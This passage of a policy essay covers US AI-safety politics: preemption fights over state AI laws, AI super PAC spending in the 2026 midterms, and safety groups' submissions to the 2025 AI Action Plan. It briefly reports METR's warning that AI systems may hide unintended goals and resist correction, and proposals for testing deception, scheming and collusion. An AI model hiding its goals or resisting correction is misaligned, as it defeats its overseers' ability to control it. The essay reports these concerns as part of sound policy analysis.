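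Some of Trump's allies suspected the new group of being "astroturf", a campaign that hides wealthy backers behind apparent grassroots support. The publisher Jordan Schachtel accused it of repackaging a regulatory programme for conservatives. Kremer answered that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that Humans First had separated from the centre before she joined and had taken no money from him. She said she was raising money herself.

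Her reply addresses who pays for the group now, but the charge is partly about who designed it, and the critics are right about that history. In July, Schmad (2026) added in *The hidden left-wing network powering a 'conservative' rebellion* that Humans First had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists for its protests against data centres. Many people in both parties dislike data centres, so a politically mixed protest proves little about who runs the group. But enlisting those activists was awkward for an organisation that had given up on working with the left three months earlier.

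The group's demands are better evidence of its independence. In May, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before companies release them, which is close to the licence that Aguirre wanted. But in October the group published an "America First AI Policy" platform that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). An effective altruist designing a front group would be unlikely to ask for visa restrictions, because AI safety organisations recruit researchers worldwide.

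### The coalition that beat the moratorium

The alliance between left and right had its first large success in 2025. In May a House committee approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's version, released on 5 June, instead made the ban a condition of federal funding, according to the *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI argued that the broad wording could override many kinds of state law without replacing them with federal law.

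The moratorium's opponents had little in common except wanting to keep state laws. Civil rights and consumer groups pointed to hiring, housing, health care, policing and financial services in a letter posted by the National Consumer Law Center (2025). ARI also joined a petition campaign, described in Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*. State lawmakers, attorneys general and some Republicans objected too, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In *The Flood*, Leicht later called the alliance "almost impossibly broad", ranging from Democratic convention-goers to the editors of Breitbart News, a right-wing site.

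The margin probably exaggerates the victory, because once the proposal had lost its support, senators who liked the idea had little to gain from a recorded vote for it. By September ARI's president, Brad Carson (2025), was warning in *A New Section 230* that members of Congress were preparing another attempt, which he compared to the law that has protected social media companies from liability. In December Trump tried to achieve part of the same goal by executive order.

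An alliance also needs less agreement to stop a bill than to pass one. Child safety groups, unions and AI safety groups could all oppose the moratorium for their own reasons, but it was harder for them to agree on what, if anything, would make preemption acceptable.

### What the Great American AI Act offered

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party supported it, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft ran to 269 pages, but the safety groups cared most about the first title, on frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. As DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains, it would have created four main protections:

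- Large developers would publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. Frontier developers generally would publish transparency reports and tell CAISI about critical safety incidents.
- Auditors with a licence from CAISI would examine large developers twice a year. They would check whether a developer obeyed the law and whether its safety framework was adequate.
- Employees and contractors who reported violations of federal AI rules would have protection against retaliation.
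- CAISI would have a basis in statute, which Congress had failed to give its predecessor. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) adds that the draft included $100 million for it.

The draft defined a large developer as one with revenue above $500 million. It used the same computing threshold as Biden's order but would have gone much further than that order's reporting duties. The Washington Examiner gives the penalty as $1 million per violation, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives it as up to $1 million per day.

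In exchange, the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. It defined development as what a developer does before deploying a model. States could still have regulated how people use AI, such as in companion chatbots, and enforced general laws that happen to cover AI companies. The audit and transparency rules would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

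The law firm DLA Piper thought the preemption could reach the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, while the Washington Examiner wrote that the Illinois law would survive. DLA Piper's reading fits the wording better, because the Illinois law puts duties on developers. The Illinois law is also the only one of the three that requires outside audits. Safety advocates would therefore have traded the strongest state law for a similar federal one, and lost the chance to win a stronger state law before 2029.

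### Why Americans for Responsible Innovation refused

ARI had decided to oppose preemption before the draft was public. In May it launched a petition in Massachusetts with Public Citizen, Encode and other groups, and a coalition wrote to urge Trahan, a past ally, to "reject any deal" that preempted state AI laws (Tech Oversight Project, 2026). ARI then ran advertisements in her district, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*.

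MASSterList's *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle* recounts that one of the two advertisements moved from footage of 1960s civil rights marches to a claim that "AI oligarchs" want to roll back civil rights and that Trahan is on their side. The other set alarming headlines to a mournful "Amazing Grace". Leicht adds that one of them ends on a vigil for dead children, and that the campaign did not mention the draft's safety rules.

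Carson's own argument was more measured. MacKenzie reports in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* that he said the draft would turn a floor under state AI laws into a federal ceiling and leave states unable to respond to new harms. ARI said laws protecting children online, artists and civil rights were at stake. That overstates the draft's reach, since states would have kept their general civil rights laws and their rules for chatbots already on the market. But ARI had a point, because the draft could have stopped a state from requiring developers to train chatbots not to encourage self-harm, which would be regulating development.

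Doubt about enforcement was probably the best reason to refuse. Under the draft, CAISI would license the auditors, and the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit against an AI company by filing its own. The same administration had cut "safety" from CAISI's name and distrusted strict requirements. Public Citizen's J.B. Branch said that without federal staff to pursue violations, the rules would be "just words on paper". A state law might protect people better than a stricter federal law if the state's attorney general were more willing to enforce it than the federal one.

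In *Congress Should Do Something*, the specialist Charlie Bullock (2026) also objected to the draft. He called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the preemption made it harmful on balance as written, and he wanted Congress to fix it. So it was possible to oppose the text and still be open to a compromise, though the tone of ARI's campaign made one look unlikely.

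The draft would have faced opposition even if ARI had supported it. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union gave it a "hard no", and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". NetChoice, which represents technology companies, disliked the audits. ARI then worked with state legislators on a letter against the preemption, which 203 legislators from 42 states signed, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from State Sen. Michael Moore's office.

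### Whether the refusal was costly

Leicht had wanted the draft to get a more serious hearing. He thinks the safety groups had bet that they would get better offers later, as voters paid more attention to AI and states passed more laws. In his view, they had also committed themselves to the alliance that beat the 2025 moratorium, most of whose members would never give up state laws in return for narrow rules on catastrophic risk. He calls neither choice unreasonable, but he thinks the commitment to the alliance made it very hard for the groups to reconsider waiting for a better offer.

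He concedes that the draft would probably have failed anyway, but he worries about the next member of Congress who cares about AI safety, disagrees with the movement on other subjects and is willing to make a deal. After watching what happened to Trahan, that member may expect to be scolded and targeted with an attack advertisement.

Trahan was not deterred. On 23 July, she, Obernolte and the same four supporters introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, covering safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). The bill still included preemption, now as a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk. One supporter, Scott Peters, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving it.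 In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) agreed that the bill was better but still objected to the preemption and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers.

That is fairly good evidence for the first bet. Seven weeks of pressure produced an offer that ARI preferred, and Illinois had signed its audit law by August. It is weaker evidence about Leicht's main concern, because nobody can count the politicians who quietly decided to leave AI alone. The better offer also wasn't yet law, since the FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

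In August, Knapp, of the Alliance for Secure AI, suggested that Congress could pass safety rules and leave the dispute over state powers for later. He argued that California, New York and Illinois were in effect writing a national standard, so the feared patchwork of 50 regimes "bears little resemblance to reality". His proposal makes sense for safety advocates, but it asks supporters of preemption to accept federal safety rules without getting preemption in return.

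Waiting a year or two for a better law does little harm if dangerous systems are ten years away, but many funders and staff of AI safety groups expect them much sooner. Some of those people were also spending heavily on the elections.

### Who paid for the two sides

Two networks of super PACs led the election fight over AI. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and followed a model that the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how an industry using this model raises a huge fund, spends it to punish candidates who favour regulation, and gives money to allies in both parties. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Its donors wanted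 one federal law to replace the states' AI laws.

Public First, a network that funds campaigns, launched some months later to oppose it. Carson, who criticized Trahan's draft, speaks for Public First as well as leading ARI. The network has one super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. Much of its money comes from the AI company Anthropic, which gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own.

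Anthropic barred the use of its gift on elections. This restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because a nonprofit that spends one donor's money on public education can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website. It gave nearly $10 million in one quarter to the super PAC backing its favourite candidate in New York, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

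Some critics of money in politics treat the two networks as one. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) combines donations from Anthropic and from people linked to OpenAI into one total of more than $180 million. The complaint is reasonable, because a company that pays for a campaign to regulate its own industry may well prefer some rules to others, even if it sincerely wants regulation.

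### A costly primary in New York

Sledge found that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one Democratic contest in New York City. Public First supported Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Fortune (2026) reported that, counting allied committees, the safety side spent $19 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either AI company.

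Neither side got much for its money. The safety network failed to elect its preferred candidate, despite spending more than twice as much as its opponent. Leading the Future defeated the candidate it opposed, but the winner, Lasher, then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Lasher had been the favourite from the start, so it isn't clear that the $8 million made a difference.

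After that the AI committees became cautious. Sledge calculated a few days before the November vote that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter. The investor Ron Conway regretted donating to it, according to a colleague, and Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff protested. This was presumably a further gift, since the Brockmans' earlier $25 million appears in the filings. The group even spent $200,000 on a Republican who had co-sponsored an "AI Kill Switch Act".

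### The November results

By Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on candidates by 6 November, with $44.4 million coming from the safety side and its populist allies and $27.9 million from the industry side. The industry figure may be a little low, because Hashim and Irwin had put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million in mid-October. The committees' post-election reports were due on 3 December and could still change the totals or reveal late donors. But the safety side outspent the industry by a wide margin, which few people had expected when Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million.

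The populist allies are a separate group of committees that began spending late in the campaign. They object to who controls AI, and they want the industry's money to hurt any candidate who takes it. Tomorrow Together is led by Democratic campaign veterans, and Guardrails Alliance has support from technology workers and teachers' unions. The populist committees mostly attacked candidates, while the two big networks mostly supported candidates.

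| Committees | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (industry) | Backed Jared Moskowitz in Florida, who won | Backed candidates in three competitive races, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, and all three lost |
| Public First (safety) | Backed four notable candidates, in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, and all four won | Backed five notable candidates; four lost and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won |
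| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance (populist) | Opposed one, Jimmy Gomez of California, who lost | Opposed nine, and all nine lost |

The table leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats. The general election candidate the group backed most heavily, Darline Graham, lost her Senate race in South Carolina, where her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

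Public First's own results suggest a simpler explanation, which is the candidates' party. Democrats won control of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. Leading the Future and Public First backed 13 of the candidates in the table, and party alone would have predicted every result but Ricketts's. In Moskowitz's district, the two networks backed opposing candidates, and the industry-backed Democrat beat the Republican whom the safety movement supported.

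The populists' two committees opposed ten people, and all ten lost. Supporters describe this as 11 wins out of 11 because they count Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both committees opposed, twice. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Republicans lost nearly every close race. A Democratic wave can't explain the defeat of Gomez, the only Democrat, but one race is too little evidence to draw a conclusion from.

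White (2026) calculates in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. Such counts of wins and losses don't isolate the effect of the money. Industry committees had backed many Republicans, and the total includes cryptocurrency groups with aims of their own. To measure that effect, an analyst would need similar races without the money, or candidates who did much better or worse than others in their party.

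Voters gave clearer answers when asked about the industry directly. They opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Which party is having a good year has little effect on votes about local building projects, and not enough to explain that result. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping to shape several important races.

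This is the best evidence that the third response has attracted voters, but it is less clear what those voters want. They may have opposed data centres because of electricity bills, noise or farmland, and a legislator could satisfy them without requiring audits of frontier models. Some winning candidates want to go further. Abdul El-Sayed, who beat his Republican opponent in Michigan's Senate race, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI. But safety groups will have to persuade many new members of Congress that people who voted against data centres also care about loss of control.

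### The argument for more kinds of safety money

Leicht thinks the safety movement should have more organisations with different politics before the AI companies go public. He expects the listings to bring in new donors, many of whom will want to spend on politics. In his view, only a few groups could take the money, and most of them are committed to the same strategy.

He distinguishes between using political money to make a politician care about AI safety and using it to get that politician elected. The first is fairly cheap once someone finds a message that suits the politician's voters. The second gets harder with every dollar, because a large, visible donation provokes the other side to spend as well. The New York primary is his main example. He would rather fund a range of groups, including national security hawks, technology-friendly moderates, left-wing populists and supporters of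 a pause, so that politicians of every kind could find a safety group that wouldn't embarrass them.

He takes seriously the objection that a single strong coalition with unions and child safety groups may be the right investment, because Democrats are likely to write the rules for technology and no Democrat can win against those groups and public opinion. The midterms strengthened this objection, since Democrats now control Congress and the safety movement helped elect some of them. But they don't have enough votes to pass a law alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever passes until January 2029. Four of the five notable Republicans whom Public First supported won't be in Congress to help.

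In July, Public First's nonprofit arm announced a $15 million project to win support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). At the time, Public First's super PAC for Republicans had less than $315,000 in hand.

A conservative project whose parent organisation has received money from Anthropic could face the same charge as Kremer. Leicht responds that donors should hire experienced political operatives and accept that they can't control the operatives' tactics. San Francisco donors who follow this advice may end up funding groups that oppose bills they support or want fewer visas for their colleagues.

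## What the groups asked of the AI Action Plan and what it contained

In March 2025, most of the main groups wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which had invited public comments on the AI Action Plan it was preparing. Because these responses had the same reader, they make it easier to judge how much the groups disagree than speeches and campaigns do, where advocates choose their words for different audiences. OSTP's notice in the Federal Register (2025) allowed each organisation one response of up to 15 pages. The official archive, on the website of the federal computing research programme NITRD, holds 10,068 responses.

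OSTP asked which policies would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", so a group that repeated the phrase was partly answering the question. A group's requests are better evidence of what it wanted, and they often did not match its language, with some of the toughest demands made in the most patriotic wording.

### A moratorium to protect the presidency

Nine days after Aguirre published his case against racing, FLI's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) advised the White House on how to keep "global dominance". Van Beek had spent 20 years as an adviser to John Thune, who now leads the Senate Republicans.

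His first heading is about protecting the presidency from an out-of-control AI or a "rival authority". Under it he asks for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, including any that can improve or copy themselves. He also wants federal rules requiring an off-switch in every advanced system. The switch would stop the system automatically when it behaved dangerously, and only a person could turn it back on. The most capable systems would need a dead-man's switch, which stops a system unless someone keeps confirming that it may run.

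The 13-page submission does not contain the word "safety". Van Beek mentions "the global race for AI supremacy" and presents responsible development as an advantage in it. FLI was therefore using the language of dominance to request a moratorium that would stop the race at its most important point. The moratorium makes sense in those terms, since any president would want to keep power from a machine. The talk of dominance is harder to defend, because Aguirre had just argued that a race to build such machines has no winner. Like the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FLI described the race differently to different readers.

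FLI also left out some of its older demands. The Future of Life Institute's (2024) recommendations to the Senate the previous June had chapters on liability and autonomous weapons, but Van Beek covers neither. He also doesn't propose an agreement with China, which Aguirre considers necessary. He does include ideas that suit this administration, such as a council of religious leaders to advise on AI and a whistleblower programme for reporting loss of control and "engineered social agendas".

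### What the other groups requested

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) changed its presentation more than its agenda. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) is about building trust in American AI, denying advanced chips to adversaries and reacting quickly as AI becomes more capable. The footnotes cite IAPS work from April to June 2024 on location checks for chips, smuggling of consumer graphics chips and early warnings of dangerous capabilities, so its security agenda predated Trump's second term. *Shaping America's AI Future*, IAPS's summary of the submission, adopts the administration's style, referring to "the AI golden age".

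IAPS also kept some interest in loss of control. It wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop tests for deception, scheming and collusion between AI agents. It would accept the government restructuring, moving or replacing the AI Safety Institute, as long as some federal body still tested models and set standards.

The Institute for Progress (2025), the pro-growth think tank that Watney co-founded, worried that American AI companies spend too little on security because any company that spends enough to keep out China's best hackers risks falling behind its competitors. It proposed that the government speed up permits and financing for huge data centres in "Special Compute Zones" and require strict security in return. It also wanted the Defense Department to build a pilot data centre at Security Level 4, a standard that no AI training centre met. RAND defines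 this level as enough to resist routine attacks from the most capable state hackers.

The Institute for Progress proposed a similar trade on chips. At the time, companies in most countries could import up to 1,700 advanced chips without a licence, so a smuggler with 60 shell companies could collect about 100,000, as many as the largest data centres under construction would use. The institute wanted a much lower limit in countries with suspected smuggling, but would keep the 1,700 limit there for chips with protections such as location checks. This would give chipmakers a commercial reason to add them.

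Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) made 26 recommendations, many of them about medicine, batteries and job training. It thought that biological weapons and cyberattacks were the most plausible AI catastrophes of the next four years. To act quickly, it proposed that developers of leading models be required to demonstrate strong safeguards against their models helping people make weapons of mass destruction before they could get government contracts.

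The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, told the White House that the AI Safety Institute could focus on enforcing export controls (*CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*). That would have taken the government's best model testers away from the work that other safety groups most wanted them to do. The Action Fund also recommended offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals, and it wanted stronger reporting requirements for frontier developers, less than two months after Trump had revoked the ones Biden had imposed.

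Two Washington think tanks had less need to adapt. *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called American AI dominance crucial and criticised European rules, but also recommended regular talks with China about AI security. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) based its recommendations on its existing research, asking for incident reporting, better methods of testing AI and export controls coordinated with allies.

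The research group METR gave the clearest warning about loss of control. Its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) lists three trends to plan for: AI systems are getting better at long tasks without help, they are getting better at AI research, and they will "plausibly" end up with goals nobody intended, which they will hide and resist losing. METR supported its requests with these predictions and did not mention China or dominance.

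The first table compares the language of the eight responses. It omits "security" because all eight groups used the word heavily. The entries for the Action Fund, CNAS and CSET describe their published summaries.

| Response | "Safety" | Race and leadership | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Beek, for FLI | Absent | "Race for AI supremacy" and American leadership | Named, with a moratorium to prevent it |
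| METR | Public safety | Neither | Named, as AI that hides its goals and resists correction |
| IAPS | Used for research on AI agents | A competitive edge "in the AI race" | Appears as subjects for research and testing |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Mostly in the AI Safety Institute's name | Leadership, without a race | One remark that AI should stay "under human control" |
| Institute for Progress | Mostly in the AI Safety Institute's name | A race between companies; American leadership | Not named, but warns of unexpected behaviour |
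| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Only in names | "Stay ahead in the race" | Not named |
| Chilukuri and colleagues, for CNAS | Technical safeguards against bioweapons | Dominance and leadership | Not named |
| CSET | Absent | Leadership and competition | Not named |

The second table compares what they requested.

| Response | Testing | Export controls | Incident reporting | Other countries |
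|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Beek, for FLI | Regular tests of off-switches; official red lines for dangerous models | Cover dangerous models, including open ones; chips that reveal their location | Compulsory, within 72 hours for critical incidents | No agreement proposed |
| METR | Formal standards for measuring dangerous abilities, including evading control | No request | Prepare to require reports on the largest training runs | No request |
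| IAPS | Voluntary government tests; new tests for deception | Add more chips; study location checks | Guidelines for reporting | Work with other countries' AI institutes |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | A stronger AI Safety Institute | Extend to cloud computing | Voluntary and confidential | Better access to chips for countries that make cloud companies check customers |
| Institute for Progress | An AI Safety Institute focused on national security | Add more chips; exempt some with location checks | No request | Recruit foreign researchers |
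| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | May move the institute to export enforcement | Compulsory location checks; licences for restricted chips | Stronger reporting by frontier developers | Deter rivals' most dangerous projects |
| Chilukuri and colleagues, for CNAS | More government expertise | Tighter limits on chips | A national incident database | Regular talks with China |
| CSET | Research on testing; official benchmarks | Coordinate with allies; check that controls work | Programmes for federal and high-risk private uses | Cooperation with allies on exports |

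### Where they disagreed

Almost all the groups wanted export controls and wanted the government to know more about advanced models. They disagreed mainly about whether and when to impose legal duties. FLI wanted them immediately, while METR wanted the government to prepare them in case they became necessary. IAPS relied mostly on voluntary cooperation, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also proposed using government contracts to reinforce it.

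The groups' rhetoric was a poor guide to how strict their requests were. The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that later ran out of money, was about as strict as FLI. Its *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025) proposes mandatory audits of AI companies by outsiders. Yet its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) begins by strongly agreeing with the White House that the US can secure its position as "the leader in AI". METR asked for much less than either group, even though its vocabulary sounded like that of an opponent of the administration and theirs sounded like that of allies.

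The groups also disagreed about powerful open models. Van Beek argued that a company giving away a dangerous model is arming America's adversaries, so he wanted export controls with no exception for open models. The Institute for Progress also wanted to keep models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities secret, but it wanted prizes and free hosting to help other American open models spread. CSET supported open models because they let smaller organisations take part in AI development.

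Some older safety demands had nearly disappeared. FLI, IAPS, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Progress did not propose general liability for harm caused by AI or a licence requirement for developing models. The licences in Van Beek's submission, like those in Aguirre's essay, are for clusters of chips. Google asked to limit developers' liability when others misuse their models, according to Just Security's survey of the responses.

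Proposals for international agreements were almost as rare. The CNAS experts, who had begun by praising dominance, came closest to making one. FLI, the best-known American advocate of a treaty, did not propose one, perhaps because it saw no point in doing so to this White House.

### What the plan contained

The White House describes AI development as a race and predicts, in a passage quoted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Nothing in the AI Action Plan would slow the development of more powerful AI.

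The plan still contains much that safety researchers had wanted. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a plain-text copy, has a section on "interpretability, control, and robustness". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and why it gives a particular answer. The White House admits that experts often can't explain a model's output, which makes it hard to predict what the system will do and risky to use it where lives are at stake. It proposes a research programme under DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for ambitious technology, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Federal agencies would also organise an event where academics look for weaknesses in AI systems.

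The plan does not define "control." Safety researchers use "AI control" for methods that prevent a model from doing harm even if it is trying to, while a general may just want a system that follows orders. DARPA could fund either kind of work.

On evaluation, CAISI and other parts of NIST would publish guidelines to help federal agencies test the AI they use. The government would support research on measuring AI and hold meetings for agencies and researchers at least twice a year. CAISI would also work with national security agencies on tests for dangerous capabilities, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* welcomed. None of this requires companies to test their models or to hold back those that do badly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* compares the proposed system to drug approval, which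 is far too generous, because a company can't sell a new drug until regulators approve it.

The plan's biosecurity section is more binding. It would require institutions that receive federal money to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. But a customer could split a dangerous sequence among several suppliers so that no single order looks suspicious. The Johns Hopkins researchers proposed a shared database to catch this, but thought it would probably need money from Congress.

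On other points, the White House did the opposite of what FLI had recommended. Van Beek wanted tougher antitrust enforcement against large AI companies, but the plan orders a review of the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations to ensure they don't unduly burden AI innovation. He wanted export controls on powerful open models, but the plan encourages open models and leaves their release "fundamentally up to the developer". The plan also doesn't include the moratorium or the compulsory off-switches he proposed.

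The plan's treatment of state laws is less clear. Agencies were to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would check whether state AI laws interfered with its work. But the plan also says that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", without explaining how officials should tell such laws from burdensome ones.

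### Who else had asked for the same things

A match between a request and the plan does not show that the request caused the match. Every response had to include a statement letting the government reuse its contents "without attribution", so even a copied paragraph would be uncredited. The table shows who else supported the main items. Company positions come from Just Security's survey unless the table names another source.

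| Subject | In the plan | Safety and security groups | Companies, officials and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and control | A DARPA research programme | The Institute for Progress wanted a project as ambitious as the Human Genome Project; IAPS and CNAS wanted research on reliability | Just Security's discussion of security and safety mentions no company request |
| Evaluation | Guidelines, research and national security tests | All eight wanted more testing or expertise in some form, apart from the Action Fund's idea of moving the institute | Anthropic wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute and strengthen it; OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it |
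| Biosecurity | DNA screening for federally funded institutions | Americans for Responsible Innovation, CNAS and CSET | Biden's science office had published a screening framework in September 2024 |
| Secure data centres | High-security centres for the military and intelligence agencies | The Institute for Progress wanted a pilot; IAPS wanted security standards | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wanted more data centres and energy |
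| Export controls | Stronger enforcement, including location checks on chips | Nearly all | Anthropic wanted action on smuggling; Congress had the Chip Security Act before it |
| Open models | Encouraged | CSET and the Institute for Progress in favour; FLI against releasing the most dangerous | The Center for Democracy and Technology and the Center for Data Innovation in favour |
| Effects on jobs | Official studies and a new research hub | FLI wanted a count of effects by state | Anthropic wanted the White House to monitor the economy |
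| State laws | Possible loss of federal money | FLI, IAPS, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Progress did not raise them in March | Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable wanted preemption |

Many others made similar requests on export controls, evaluation and biosecurity, so the safety groups' own contribution is impossible to isolate. Officials could have taken the biosecurity measure from their predecessors. Location checks were a specialist idea in 2024, when IAPS published its work on them, but by July 2025 they had sponsors in Congress. The groups may have influenced the plan indirectly by helping the idea gain acceptance in Congress.

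The plan's support for interpretability research is the most likely example of the groups' direct influence. The Institute for Progress had argued that unreliable AI slows military adoption, and it suggested that defence agencies coordinate the research. The White House gave the same reason and put a defence agency in charge. The evidence is circumstantial, because AE Studio and others had been making a similar argument for months. Dean Ball, an OSTP adviser who was the plan's main staff drafter according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, might also have thought of it independently.

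The plan omitted the requests that no large company supported and the administration had no reason of its own to want, such as FLI's moratorium. This fits an account in which the White House mostly chose policies it already liked from a very long list of proposals. It also fits one that gives advocates more credit, in which they noticed what the administration might accept and supplied good versions of it. The texts alone can't show which account is right.

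### Relief, and anger about the states

Many safety advocates had expected much worse. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, published two days after the release, reported that almost everyone its author spoke to that week was pleasantly surprised. Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the plan "cautiously promising". Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, who was trying to win over conservatives, was "pretty happy" with much of it.

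FLI also gave the plan qualified praise. Its representative Michael Kleinman called some parts a "step in the right direction", but he thought the White House had missed an opportunity to discuss loss of control explicitly and that the plan was "at best a start". FLI rejects the AI race, but it could evidently still welcome research on controlling AI from a government determined to win that race. It did not have to give up any of its demands to do so.

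Some of the warmth came from low expectations, because advocates had feared that the plan would revive the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate had just rejected. Several groups also had an interest in presenting the plan as their own success. MacKenzie, in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, listed seven areas in which the plan included proposals from Americans for Responsible Innovation, among them export controls, biosecurity and incident response. His list does not mention the group's requests for whistleblower protection, safeguards as a condition of government contracts or identity checks on cloud customers. In *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology likewise said it was "heartened" to find its concerns in the administration's orders.

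Specialists liked parts of the plan but immediately asked for more. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed the work on interpretability, standards and evaluation. Researchers at IAPS praised the high-security data centres but warned that they would not withstand the best state hackers unless DARPA urgently funded new security research. Transformer pointed out that nobody knew how much money the interpretability programme would get. The administration had just relaxed its controls on the H20, an Nvidia chip that both IAPS and the Institute for Progress had wanted to keep from China.

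Civil rights and consumer groups reacted very differently. *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) collected statements from across politics and industry. The American Civil Liberties Union accused Trump of trying to restrict state laws without authority from Congress, and Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, called the funding threat a "zombie AI moratorium". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, objected to a rule that the government should buy only language models free from "ideological bias", because officials would be favouring some views over others. Many of these groups cared more about hiring, policing and electricity bills than about interpretability, much like the coalition behind the People's AI Action Plan.

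Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology liked the plan's sections on evaluation, security and open models, but called the plan as a whole a "missed opportunity". Kleinman had used the same phrase about the plan's silence on loss of control, whereas Jain was referring to the harm AI already does to people.

The safety groups shared the consumer groups' anger only over state laws. Carson praised the biosecurity and interpretability sections but, in the same statement, called the threat to state safeguards "cause for concern." MacKenzie went further, calling the policy a directive to deny AI funding to states with AI regulations. The text is milder, since it applies only where a state's rules might make the funding less effective. But Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports noted that no state could tell which of its laws would count as burdensome or which federal money was at risk. Legislators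 might therefore hesitate to pass even laws that the administration would have tolerated.

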